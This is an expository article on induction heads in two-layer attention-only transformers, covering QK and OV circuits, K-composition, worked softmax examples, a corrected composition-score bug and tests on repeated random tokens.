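# Induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers as a complete explanation of in-context copying

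## Attention-only transformers and what a complete explanation would be

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first account of these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied a very small transformer with two attention layers and none of the MLP layers found in full-size models. They explained the copying with a circuit of two heads. The head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, and the head in the second layer uses that record to find what to copy.

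Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computation that a trained network performs, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Most of their results cover a fragment of a large model, but the two-layer model is so small that they have claimed to explain nearly all of it. The literature does not always distinguish how much of the model's copying the two-head circuit explains from how much of the whole model it explains.

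### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. At each position in a text, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next.

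The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in ten gives 2.30. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Researchers usually report the average loss over many thousands of tokens. Small differences in this average matter, since a drop of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has risen by about 10%.

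The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a matrix $W_E$. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits. In the small models that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained for their follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the vector has 768 entries and each layer has twelve attention heads.

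Standard transformers alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs because they wanted a clean treatment of attention, and they admitted having had much less success in understanding MLPs. This is a large omission, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their equations also leave out two smaller features, biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the stream before each layer), on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb most of their effect.

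### What an attention head does

Attention heads are the only parts of such a model that move information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query at the present position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax converts the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and writes the result into the stream at the present position. Up to a scaling constant inside the softmax,

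$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(q_i \cdot k_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is arithmetically the same as giving each head its own output matrix $W_O$ and adding the outputs. The heads in a layer are therefore independent and their contributions add, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

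Queries and keys appear only multiplied together, as $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, and the value and output matrices appear only as the product $W_O W_V$. A head therefore has two separable parts: the QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns held fixed. Setting normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity of an attention-only model comes from computing the attention patterns.

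### Path expansion, bigrams and skip-trigrams

Because everything apart from the attention patterns is linear, one can expand the model from a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. They began with a model that has no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is a vector with a one in the slot for the current token and zeros elsewhere. Since these logits depend only on the current token, the best the model can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

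One attention layer adds one term per head:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The bigram path remains, and in a deeper model it supplies the bigram statistics that the other paths miss. In each head's term, the matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is how much attending to token A raises or lowers the logit of token C. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives how strongly the present token B attends back to A. Together the two matrices describe rules of the form "A … B, then C", with any amount of text between A and B. Elhage and colleagues named these rules skip-trigrams.

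Splitting a rule about three tokens into two tables about pairs can make a head promote wrong combinations. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". The QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found these errors in their one-layer models and could predict them from the weights.

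Much of what the one-layer heads do is crude copying. The OV circuit raises the probability of whichever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. By a summary measure computed from the weights, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree. Such a head's attention does not depend on what preceded the earlier token, so it raises the probability of a name that has already occurred wherever a name would fit. A single layer comes close to real sequence copying in one case. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" when none does. Some heads, at the fragment "R", attend back to the whole word " Ralph" and promote "alph".

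A one-layer model cannot, in general, match on the preceding token. The attention score between two positions depends on the tokens at those positions, so it cannot depend on the token before the attended one unless an earlier head has already written that information there. Experiments that train transformers on first-order Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, fit this limit. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2025), which itself studies the single-layer case, cites as a key finding of this research that models with two or more layers consistently develop an induction head mechanism, unlike single-layer models.

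A second layer adds many more terms to the sum. With two layers of twelve heads, the logits come from 169 paths: the direct one, 24 that run through a single head, and 144 that run through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. The second layer's attention scores also have more terms. Leaving position information aside, a second-layer head reads the sum of thirteen pieces, the token's embedding and the outputs of twelve first-layer heads. Its queries and keys therefore have thirteen pieces each, and its attention score is a sum of 169 products. The simplest account of an induction head needs just one of these products, in which the query comes from the present token's embedding and the key from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. If that account is complete, the other 168 products should have almost no effect on where the head attends.

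### When a model counts as understood

Path expansion is exact, up to the simplifications about biases and normalisation, so one could argue that writing a model out in this form explains it. Elhage and colleagues partly agreed in the case of one-layer models. In their view "there's no longer any algorithmic mystery", and one understands the model in the way one understands a giant linear regression by looking at its coefficients, or a large database by knowing what a query to it does. But a single expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and without some way of summarising them there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

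The first half of that answer needs a qualification, which Elhage and colleagues mention only in a note. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one earlier token attends less to the others. A token's effect therefore depends on the rest of the context, which a list of skip-trigrams with fixed effects would miss. The weights contain all the information, but one cannot read the behaviour off them entry by entry.

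Claims about the two-layer model have been bolder. Elhage and colleagues called their own work "initial, very preliminary steps", but a few months later Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping group, wrote that it had given a "near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models function. They added that induction heads appear to be the primary source of in-context learning in the two-layer models. By in-context learning they meant the fall in loss as the context gets longer, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. That confidence persists in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, where Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the two-head circuit as "sufficient to implement the induction behaviour" in the small model.

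Whether such statements are right matters a good deal to at least one school of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" programme whose proponents hold that only full understanding of a model can rule out hidden failure modes. A transformer with two layers and no MLPs should be close to the easiest case for this programme.

### Three claims about one circuit

The narrowest claim is that the circuit explains where the induction heads attend and what they write. Researchers can test this directly by reading the weights, by replacing a head's attention with an idealised pattern, or by using causal scrubbing and path patching, which replace activations in parts of the network with activations from other inputs to check whether a proposed explanation holds. Artificial tasks and mathematical proofs help less, because they show that training can produce such a circuit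 but not that a particular language model contains it in pure form.

Elhage and colleagues called the two-head version the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that other two-layer models match on more than one preceding token. They later found a bug in their software and corrected a diagram of the model they had analysed. The corrected version shows two of the model's induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and a head can pass that test while doing other things on ordinary text.

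A broader claim is that the circuit explains all the in-context copying in the model, meaning every case in which the model predicts a token because it followed the same token, or a similar passage, earlier on. The obvious alternative explanation is the crude copying heads found in one-layer models. These raise the probability of any earlier token that would fit, which in a repeated passage will often be the right one. Olsson and colleagues rejected this explanation because one-layer models also have copying heads yet show much less in-context learning. This is a good argument against crude copying as the main explanation, but it does not show that crude copying contributes nothing once induction heads are present. In-context learning is also a wider category than copying, since a longer context helps prediction in other ways. Removing heads one at a time gives more direct evidence, as does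 checking whether copying improves when induction heads form during training. A survey of the remaining heads can show whether any of them also copy.

Taken literally, "near-complete account" goes further still and covers the whole model, including what it does when nothing repeats. Most of the heads have no part in the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues judged that most heads in their two-layer model do not combine substantially with other heads, and suggested treating them as a larger collection of skip-trigrams. They made that judgement before the correction to their diagram, which showed more interaction between heads than they had thought. Even if the judgement holds, it explains those heads only in the sense that one can explain a regression with billions of coefficients. Settling the claim about the whole model requires studying the other heads, however good the evidence about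 the induction circuit is.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Many of the experiments rely on ablation, removing a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero. Others replace the output with its average or with its value on an unrelated input. The choice of method can change the result.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades when one ablates the component. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when one ablates everything else. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Let $M$ be a measure of performance on the behaviour and $S$ the set of components in question:

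$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})} .$$

A head's scores for necessity and sufficiency can differ. If two heads can each do the same job alone, ablating either one changes little, so neither looks necessary although each is sufficient. An induction head is necessary but not sufficient, because ablating it impairs copying, but it depends on the head in the layer below to determine where it attends.

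By these definitions, the survey's sentence about induction is stronger than the evidence listed beneath it. Barez and colleagues cite ablations in which in-context learning suffers without induction heads, an analysis showing that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and the abrupt appearance of induction heads during training. The ablations test whether the heads are necessary, but none of the three involves disabling the rest of the model and checking that the copying survives. On a weaker reading the sentence is true, since two heads with the right weights can carry out the induction rule. One has to measure whether the two kinds of head in a trained model account for all its copying on real text. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so there is little reason to expect a perfect score.

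## How a previous-token head and an induction head copy a repeated sequence

Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which mentions the Dursley family several times. The tokeniser splits the surname into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the full name has appeared, the model can predict "ley" the next time it reaches "D", "urs". The same circuit continues repeated strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

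### The circuit step by step

An example text has ten tokens, numbered from 1 to 10: a special start marker, "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "and", "then", "Mrs", "D", "urs". At position 10 the model should predict "ley", which appeared at position 5.

In the first layer (layer 0, since researchers count from zero), the previous-token head has already attended from position 5 to position 4. Its attention depends almost entirely on position, not on which token is there. Its OV circuit copied the identity of the token at position 4 into the residual stream at position 5, so the stream there now holds the information that the current token is "ley" and that it follows "urs". The head does the same at every position, so the stream at position 6 holds the information that "and" follows "ley".

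The next layer must distinguish "follows urs" from "is urs". In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), each token $a$ has its usual embedding $w_E(a)$, and the previous-token head turns that into another vector, $w_1(a)$, which stands for "follows $a$". The residual stream has room for both because a head typically writes to only a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream.

In layer 1, the induction head computes a query at position 10 from the embedding of "urs". It computes keys at all ten positions from the "follows" part of the stream and compares the query with them. Only position 5 carries "follows urs", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then reads the other information at position 5, "this token is ley", and writes a vector into position 10 that raises the logit of "ley".

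The induction head therefore uses different information to choose a position and to decide what to copy from it. As Olsson and colleagues observe, the identity of the attended token hardly affects where the head attends, but it determines what the head outputs. The rule works for arbitrary pairs of tokens because the weights don't need to record that "ley" tends to follow "urs". The induction head's attention pattern alone shows that the head attends to the right token, but not how it selects that token.

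### Q-, K- and V-composition

A head in layer 1 reads the residual stream through three matrices, and the output of a layer-0 head can matter through any of them. In Q-composition the earlier output changes the later head's queries. In K-composition it changes the keys, and in V-composition the values. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the original paper, gives an example of each in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, using the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

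- With Q-composition, an earlier component notices "located" and adds "expect a place name" to the stream at "in", which shapes the query there.
- With K-composition, an earlier component marks "Tower" as the last token of a proper noun, so that later heads can find it.
- With V-composition, the stream at "Tower" already contains "is in Paris", and a later head moves that information to "in".

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition is mathematically simpler because it changes only what that head moves. If head $h_1$ feeds the values of head $h_2$, the pair acts like a single extra head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads composed in this way would fetch the token two places back. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single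 head like this because their effects pass through the softmax.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses these distinctions to choose which connections to ablate in a two-layer model that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The minimal induction circuit needs only K-composition, which was also prominent when Elhage and colleagues measured composition in their model's weights.

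### The score that K-composition produces

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and leave aside layer normalisation and position information. After layer 0, the stream at position $j$ is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layer-0 heads:

$$x_j = e_j + \sum_h \sum_{m \le j} A^h_{jm}\, W^h_{OV}\, e_m .$$

The induction head's score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ is $x_i^\top W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, x_j$. Of the 169 products in this score, the minimal circuit needs only the one that pairs the query token's embedding with the previous-token head's output:

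$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\, e_m \;\approx\; e_i^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1}.$$

The approximation is exact when the previous-token head puts all its attention on position $j-1$. In the example, $i$ is 10 and $j$ is 5, so the formula compares "urs" at position 10 with "urs" at position 4. The resulting score applies to position 5, where "ley" is.

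Elhage and colleagues write the same term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. The first factor is the identity because information on the query side stays at its own position. The second factor describes the key side, where the previous-token head moves information forward by one position. The last factor, $W = W_E^\top W^{\text{ind}}_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} W_E$, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the score between a query from $a$ and a key at a position immediately after $b$.

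For induction, the entry in $W$ for "urs" with "urs" must exceed the entries for "urs" with other tokens, and the same must hold for every other token in the vocabulary. Ideally, $W$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, with zeros off the diagonal. No single head can achieve this because its queries and keys have 64 dimensions, which limits $W$ to rank 64, whereas an identity matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 has rank 50,000. The diagonal entries can still be the largest in their rows, but many unrelated pairs of tokens will get scores somewhat above or below zero.

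### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how softmax turns scores into attention. Suppose that a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0. With ten positions, the attention from position 10 to the matching position is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} = \frac{148.4}{157.4} \approx 0.94 .$$

Real previous-token heads also put some attention on other tokens. Nanda gives the example of a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. If the head in the toy example puts only 0.6 of its attention on the previous token, the match score falls in proportion, from 5 to 3, and attention to the match falls to $e^3/(e^3+9)$, or 0.69.

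That figure assumes that the other 0.4 of the previous-token head's attention goes to tokens that match nothing, such as the start marker. If it goes to the current token instead, the stream at each "urs" is partly marked as following "urs". Positions 4 and 10 then each get a score of 2, and attention to "ley" drops to 0.48.

The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows which of these cases is closer to a trained model, using a two-layer attention-only model from Nanda's TransformerLens library with eight heads per layer. Given position information alone, the previous-token head attends almost perfectly one place back. When it also receives token embeddings, it divides most of its attention between the previous token and the start marker, with about 0.07 on the current token and 0.07 on the token two places back. Most of the attention that misses the previous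 token is therefore harmless, because it goes to the start marker.

If "urs" has occurred twice before, once followed by "ley" and once by something else, two positions score 5 and eight score 0, so each of the two receives about 0.49 of the attention. If "ley" followed both times, the two shares add up to 0.97, so consistent repetition makes the copying slightly stronger. With a high enough match score, the head weights each candidate by how often it has followed "urs" in the text so far, which in effect computes bigram statistics for this one document.

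The TransformerLens model comes close to the even split. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tests it on sequences of random tokens in which A occurs once before B, later once before C, and again at the end. The model gives B and C roughly equal probability when both are far from the end. When the second A is within four tokens of the final one, C becomes more likely and B's probability stays about the same.

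This bias toward recent tokens remains after removing the positional embeddings from the model, and even after setting almost any seven of the eight layer-0 heads to zero. The post's proposed explanation is that many layer-0 heads average over all the tokens so far, and the average of fifty unrelated vectors is shorter than the average of two. The keys therefore change with position even when the model has no position information. If this is right, the bias is a by-product of how attention works, and the model need not have learned it because it was useful.

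High attention to B does not guarantee that the model gives B a high probability. In the same TransformerLens model, B gets an average probability of only about 0.06 when A reappears after a single A B in random text, compared with 0.00002 for a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. Going from a uniform guess to 0.06 requires B's logit to rise by about 8 relative to the others, so the copying is strong even though predicting B would usually be wrong.

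### Why one unmodified layer cannot do it

A one-layer model has no earlier head to record what came before "ley". If position 4 had held "ton" instead of "urs", the score from the final "urs" to "ley" at position 5 would be the same. Attention to "ley" might change slightly, because the score for position 4 also enters the softmax, but it would not change relative to the other positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A "initially have no shared information".

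A single head can find the earlier "urs" by matching identical tokens, but attending to it does not solve the problem. Information in these models moves only forwards, so position 4 contains no information about which token came next. The head could promote the tokens that usually follow "urs" in the training data, but the bigram path already does this. Adding more heads to the layer does not help, because heads in the same layer cannot take each other's outputs as input.

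This is an informal argument, and mathematicians have since proved formal lower bounds. It also indicates what a single layer lacks, namely keys that depend on the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues supplied them directly in what they called a smeared-key model, where each head has one extra trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes neighbouring keys:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}.$$

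The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "ley" is the key that "urs" would normally have, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed the large improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) starts from the same question of whether a small change to attention would let a single layer perform induction.

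### Matching more than one token

The minimal circuit matches on a single token, which is often poor evidence of what comes next. If "urs" occurred earlier in both "Dursley" and "bursar", matching "urs" alone does not determine which continuation to copy. A head that also matched the preceding token, "D" or "b", could distinguish the two.

Elhage and colleagues describe how a two-layer model can do this. Some models have a layer-0 head that attends a little further back than the previous token. At "ley", this head can record that "D" came two places earlier. At the final "urs", the ordinary previous-token head has recorded that "D" came just before. The induction head can compare the two records, which adds a term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$ to its attention scores, with the query side shifted by one position and the key side by two. This mechanism combines Q-composition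 with K-composition, so it falls outside the minimal circuit.

In the toy example, suppose a match on "D" adds 2 to the score. The position after "Durs" then scores 7 and the position after "burs" scores 5. Attention to these positions changes from 0.49 each to 0.88 and 0.12. When the main term produces a tie, softmax amplifies even a small difference in scores, so an extra term that looks small in the weights can still have a large effect on some predictions.

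The TransformerLens model has this ability. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tested it on random sequences of the form A X B … C X D … A X, where only the token before X indicates whether B or D should follow. The model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. The gap shrank as the repeated sequences got longer. At length five the probabilities were 0.052 and 0.044, and at length six the gap disappeared.

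The additional information came mostly from a "look-back-two" head, which spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens and attends most strongly to the token two places back. Such a head records something like a weighted average of recent tokens, and one test suggested that it is not very sensitive to their order. It could therefore match a reordered phrase as if it were a repeated one.

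Two layers can in principle preserve token order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that matches exactly on the last $k$ tokens. One layer-0 head summarises the last $k$ tokens including the current one, and another summarises the $k$ tokens before the current one. Each summary is a sum weighted by powers of three, so different orderings give different sums. The second layer then attends wherever the summaries agree. This construction uses MLP layers and hand-picked weights, so it shows what two layers can represent but is little evidence of what an attention-only model learns. In trained models, *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) also found some induction heads that take account of what preceded the repeated token. Causal scrubbing can test how much matching on several tokens contributes in a two-layer model.

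### Similar tokens, and no match at all

Because the match depends on dot products between vectors, tokens with similar embeddings partly match each other. An induction head can therefore continue A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. In a two-layer attention-only model, this resemblance has to come mostly from the embeddings, such as those of the capitalised and uncapitalised forms of a word.

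Larger models can match on more abstract features that earlier layers have computed. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 40-layer model that, when given the same passage in English, French and German, attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. The same head also copies repeated random tokens. Nanda's best guess is that such a head maps tokens from all three languages into a shared space of meanings, where a literal repetition is the closest possible match. That would make literal copying a special case of a more general operation.

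When no earlier token matches, the head's attention weights must still sum to one. If all ten positions scored zero, the head would attend 0.1 to each and write an average of their value vectors. Induction heads avoid this by attending to the start marker, whose value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing. Suppose the start marker in the toy example scores 3 against every query. It then gets 0.69 of the attention when nothing matches. A match that scores 5 still gets 0.84, about 0.10 less than if the start marker scored 0.

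The special role of the first position can make copying fail in the TransformerLens model. The model normally gives B a probability of about 0.055 after A B … A. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that this probability drops to about 0.000007 when the first A is the first token of the text, with no start marker before it. The rule "find the earlier A and copy what followed" does not predict this failure, which probably occurs because training texts always began with a marker.

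### Pointer arithmetic

A model can also find "ley" by its position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods. In the position-based method, the layer-0 head is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. At the second "urs", it attends to the first "urs" at position 4 and copies the positional embedding from there into the residual stream at position 10. The induction head's query adds one to the copied position, so the head attends to position 5 and copies "ley", as in the other method. This is Q-composition, because the layer-0 head's output enters through the induction head's query.

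Adding one to a position is easy when the position vectors are sinusoidal. If position $n$ has the components $(\sin \omega n, \cos \omega n)$, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & \sin\omega \\ -\sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \sin\omega n \\ \cos\omega n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sin\omega(n+1) \\ \cos\omega(n+1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is a fixed rotation that does not depend on $n$, so the induction head's QK circuit can include it. The duplicate-token head is harder. If it only matches identical tokens, it will also attend to the current position, because every token matches itself, so it needs some additional computation to favour earlier copies.

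GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, adds position embeddings to its residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of pointer arithmetic in it. The first step of pointer arithmetic requires a duplicate-token head, and the analysis *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 also uses K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a pair in which previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5. Nanda notes that models with learned position embeddings of this kind form induction heads less easily, and guesses that having two possible solutions weakens the training signal for each.

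Anthropic's two-layer models cannot use pointer arithmetic, because Elhage and colleagues added position vectors only when computing queries and keys, never to the residual stream. A layer-0 head can therefore use position to decide where to attend, which is all a previous-token head requires. But the head's values come from token embeddings alone, so a duplicate-token head could find the earlier "urs" but would have no position to copy. The same applies to models with rotary position encoding, a popular method that makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens without adding anything to the stream.

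Nanda points out that a model can in theory compute absolute positions, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. But this would need a separate layer before the duplicate-token head and the induction head, and a two-layer model has too few layers for all three steps. In a two-layer model that does add positions to the residual stream, an induction head could pass every behavioural test without using a previous-token head.

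## Evidence from reading the weights

If the induction heads in Anthropic's models rely on a previous-token head, their weights should show it. Elhage and colleagues looked for this dependence in one trained model. For much of their analysis, they multiplied matrices and measured the result without using any text.

### How much one head reads from another

A later head can use what an earlier head wrote only if its weights respond to the same dimensions of the residual stream. To measure this for keys, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

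$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F \;\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F} .$$

Here $h_1$ is the layer-0 head and $h_2$ is the layer-1 head. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Transposing $W_{QK}$ gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ gives the score for V-composition. With twelve heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs of heads, each with three scores.

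Random matrices also produce a score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes. In a stream of 768 dimensions, this average is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. For comparison, suppose each head uses 64 dimensions and weights them equally. Before the subtraction, the score is 0 if the later head reads none of the dimensions the earlier head writes to, and 0.125 if it reads exactly those dimensions.

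In the original results, most heads had composition scores well below the random average, but one layer-0 head had significant K-composition with some of the layer-1 heads. Elhage and colleagues saw no significant Q- or V-composition anywhere in the model. The layer-0 head attends mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the token two places back.

Elhage and colleagues then examined the connected layer-1 heads on the opening of *Harry Potter*. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, so that a head attending to the start marker appears inactive. The connected heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token. For one of them, head 1.8, they also computed how much its output raised the logit of the correct token.

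K-composition does not dominate in every small attention-only model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* studies a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained to complete sentences about John and Mary. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Doing the same for values lowered it by about 93%, and for keys by only 27%. K-composition therefore dominates in Anthropic's model because of what its heads learned to do, and other two-layer models need not share this pattern.

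### The error and the corrected figure

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later published a correction. The error came from a library that the group had written to speed up arithmetic on low-rank matrices. A head's QK and OV matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so reordering a product can make a calculation much faster. Reordering is valid for some quantities, including the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$ even when one product is far smaller than the other.

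The Frobenius norm doesn't have this property. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$, with norm 1. The library swapped the factors anyway. Olah guesses that whoever wrote the code applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values, which determine the norm.

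For K-composition, the numerator should have been

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top}\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1} \rVert_F ,$$

but the library computed one of

$$\lVert W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1}\, W_Q^{h_2\top} \rVert_F \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert W_V^{h_1}\, W_Q^{h_2\top}\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} \rVert_F .$$

The intended product is large whenever the later head's keys respond to what the earlier head writes, whatever information that is. In the other two products, $W_Q^{h_2\top}$ sits directly to the right of $W_V^{h_1}$. The result is therefore large only if the earlier head reads the same kind of information that the later head's queries use and writes it where the later head's keys can read it. A previous-token head must meet both conditions for an induction head to work, so the faulty measure was very high for induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

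The model appeared to use composition for only one purpose because the measure could detect little other composition. The error affected only that one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens.

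The minimal circuit is still the main term in the explanation of these heads, but two of them need at least one more. Olah points out that this addition agrees with what the paper already said about other two-layer models, where some heads match on more than one token. But the paper had presented this model as the simple case. The weights also don't show how much the extra connection matters, since even a small term can decide between two earlier occurrences that the main term scores equally.

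### Repeated random tokens

Attention patterns on one well-known paragraph are weak evidence, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. A head that attends from the second "D" to the first "urs" may have learned something about English names, or about this book if it was in the training data. They therefore drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, put the start marker in front, and repeated the sequence three times. The induction heads attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, as they had in the paragraph.

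They consider this probably the hardest test for such a head. Random text is unlike anything in the training data, and the learned statistics that guide crude copying heads are useless in it, so a head that passes must have learned a rule that applies to tokens in general. Other groups reproduced the general result, including Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that trained its own two-layer model.

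The test is much less informative about which rule the head uses. In a random sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that some token occurs twice is only about 2%. So within one copy of the sequence, matching one token almost always picks out the same position as matching two or three. A head that uses only the previous-token head and a head that also reads from the last several tokens would produce nearly the same result. The two would differ on ordinary text, where "urs" can follow either "D" or "b".

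### Eigenvalues as a test of copying and matching

Elhage and colleagues examined the weights to check how the heads treat the whole vocabulary. If the proposed circuit is right, an induction head's expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, should increase the logit of the attended token, and its matching matrix (the $W$ in its attention score) should give higher scores to identical tokens. Both matrices are too large to inspect entry by entry, so they summarised them using eigenvalues.

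A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. For an OV matrix, $v$ is a weighted collection of tokens, for example singular nouns with positive weights and plural nouns with negative ones. If $\lambda$ is real and positive, attending to singular nouns raises the logits of singular nouns and lowers those of plural nouns. A negative $\lambda$ reverses the effect. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. The OV matrices of an untrained model appeared to follow this distribution.

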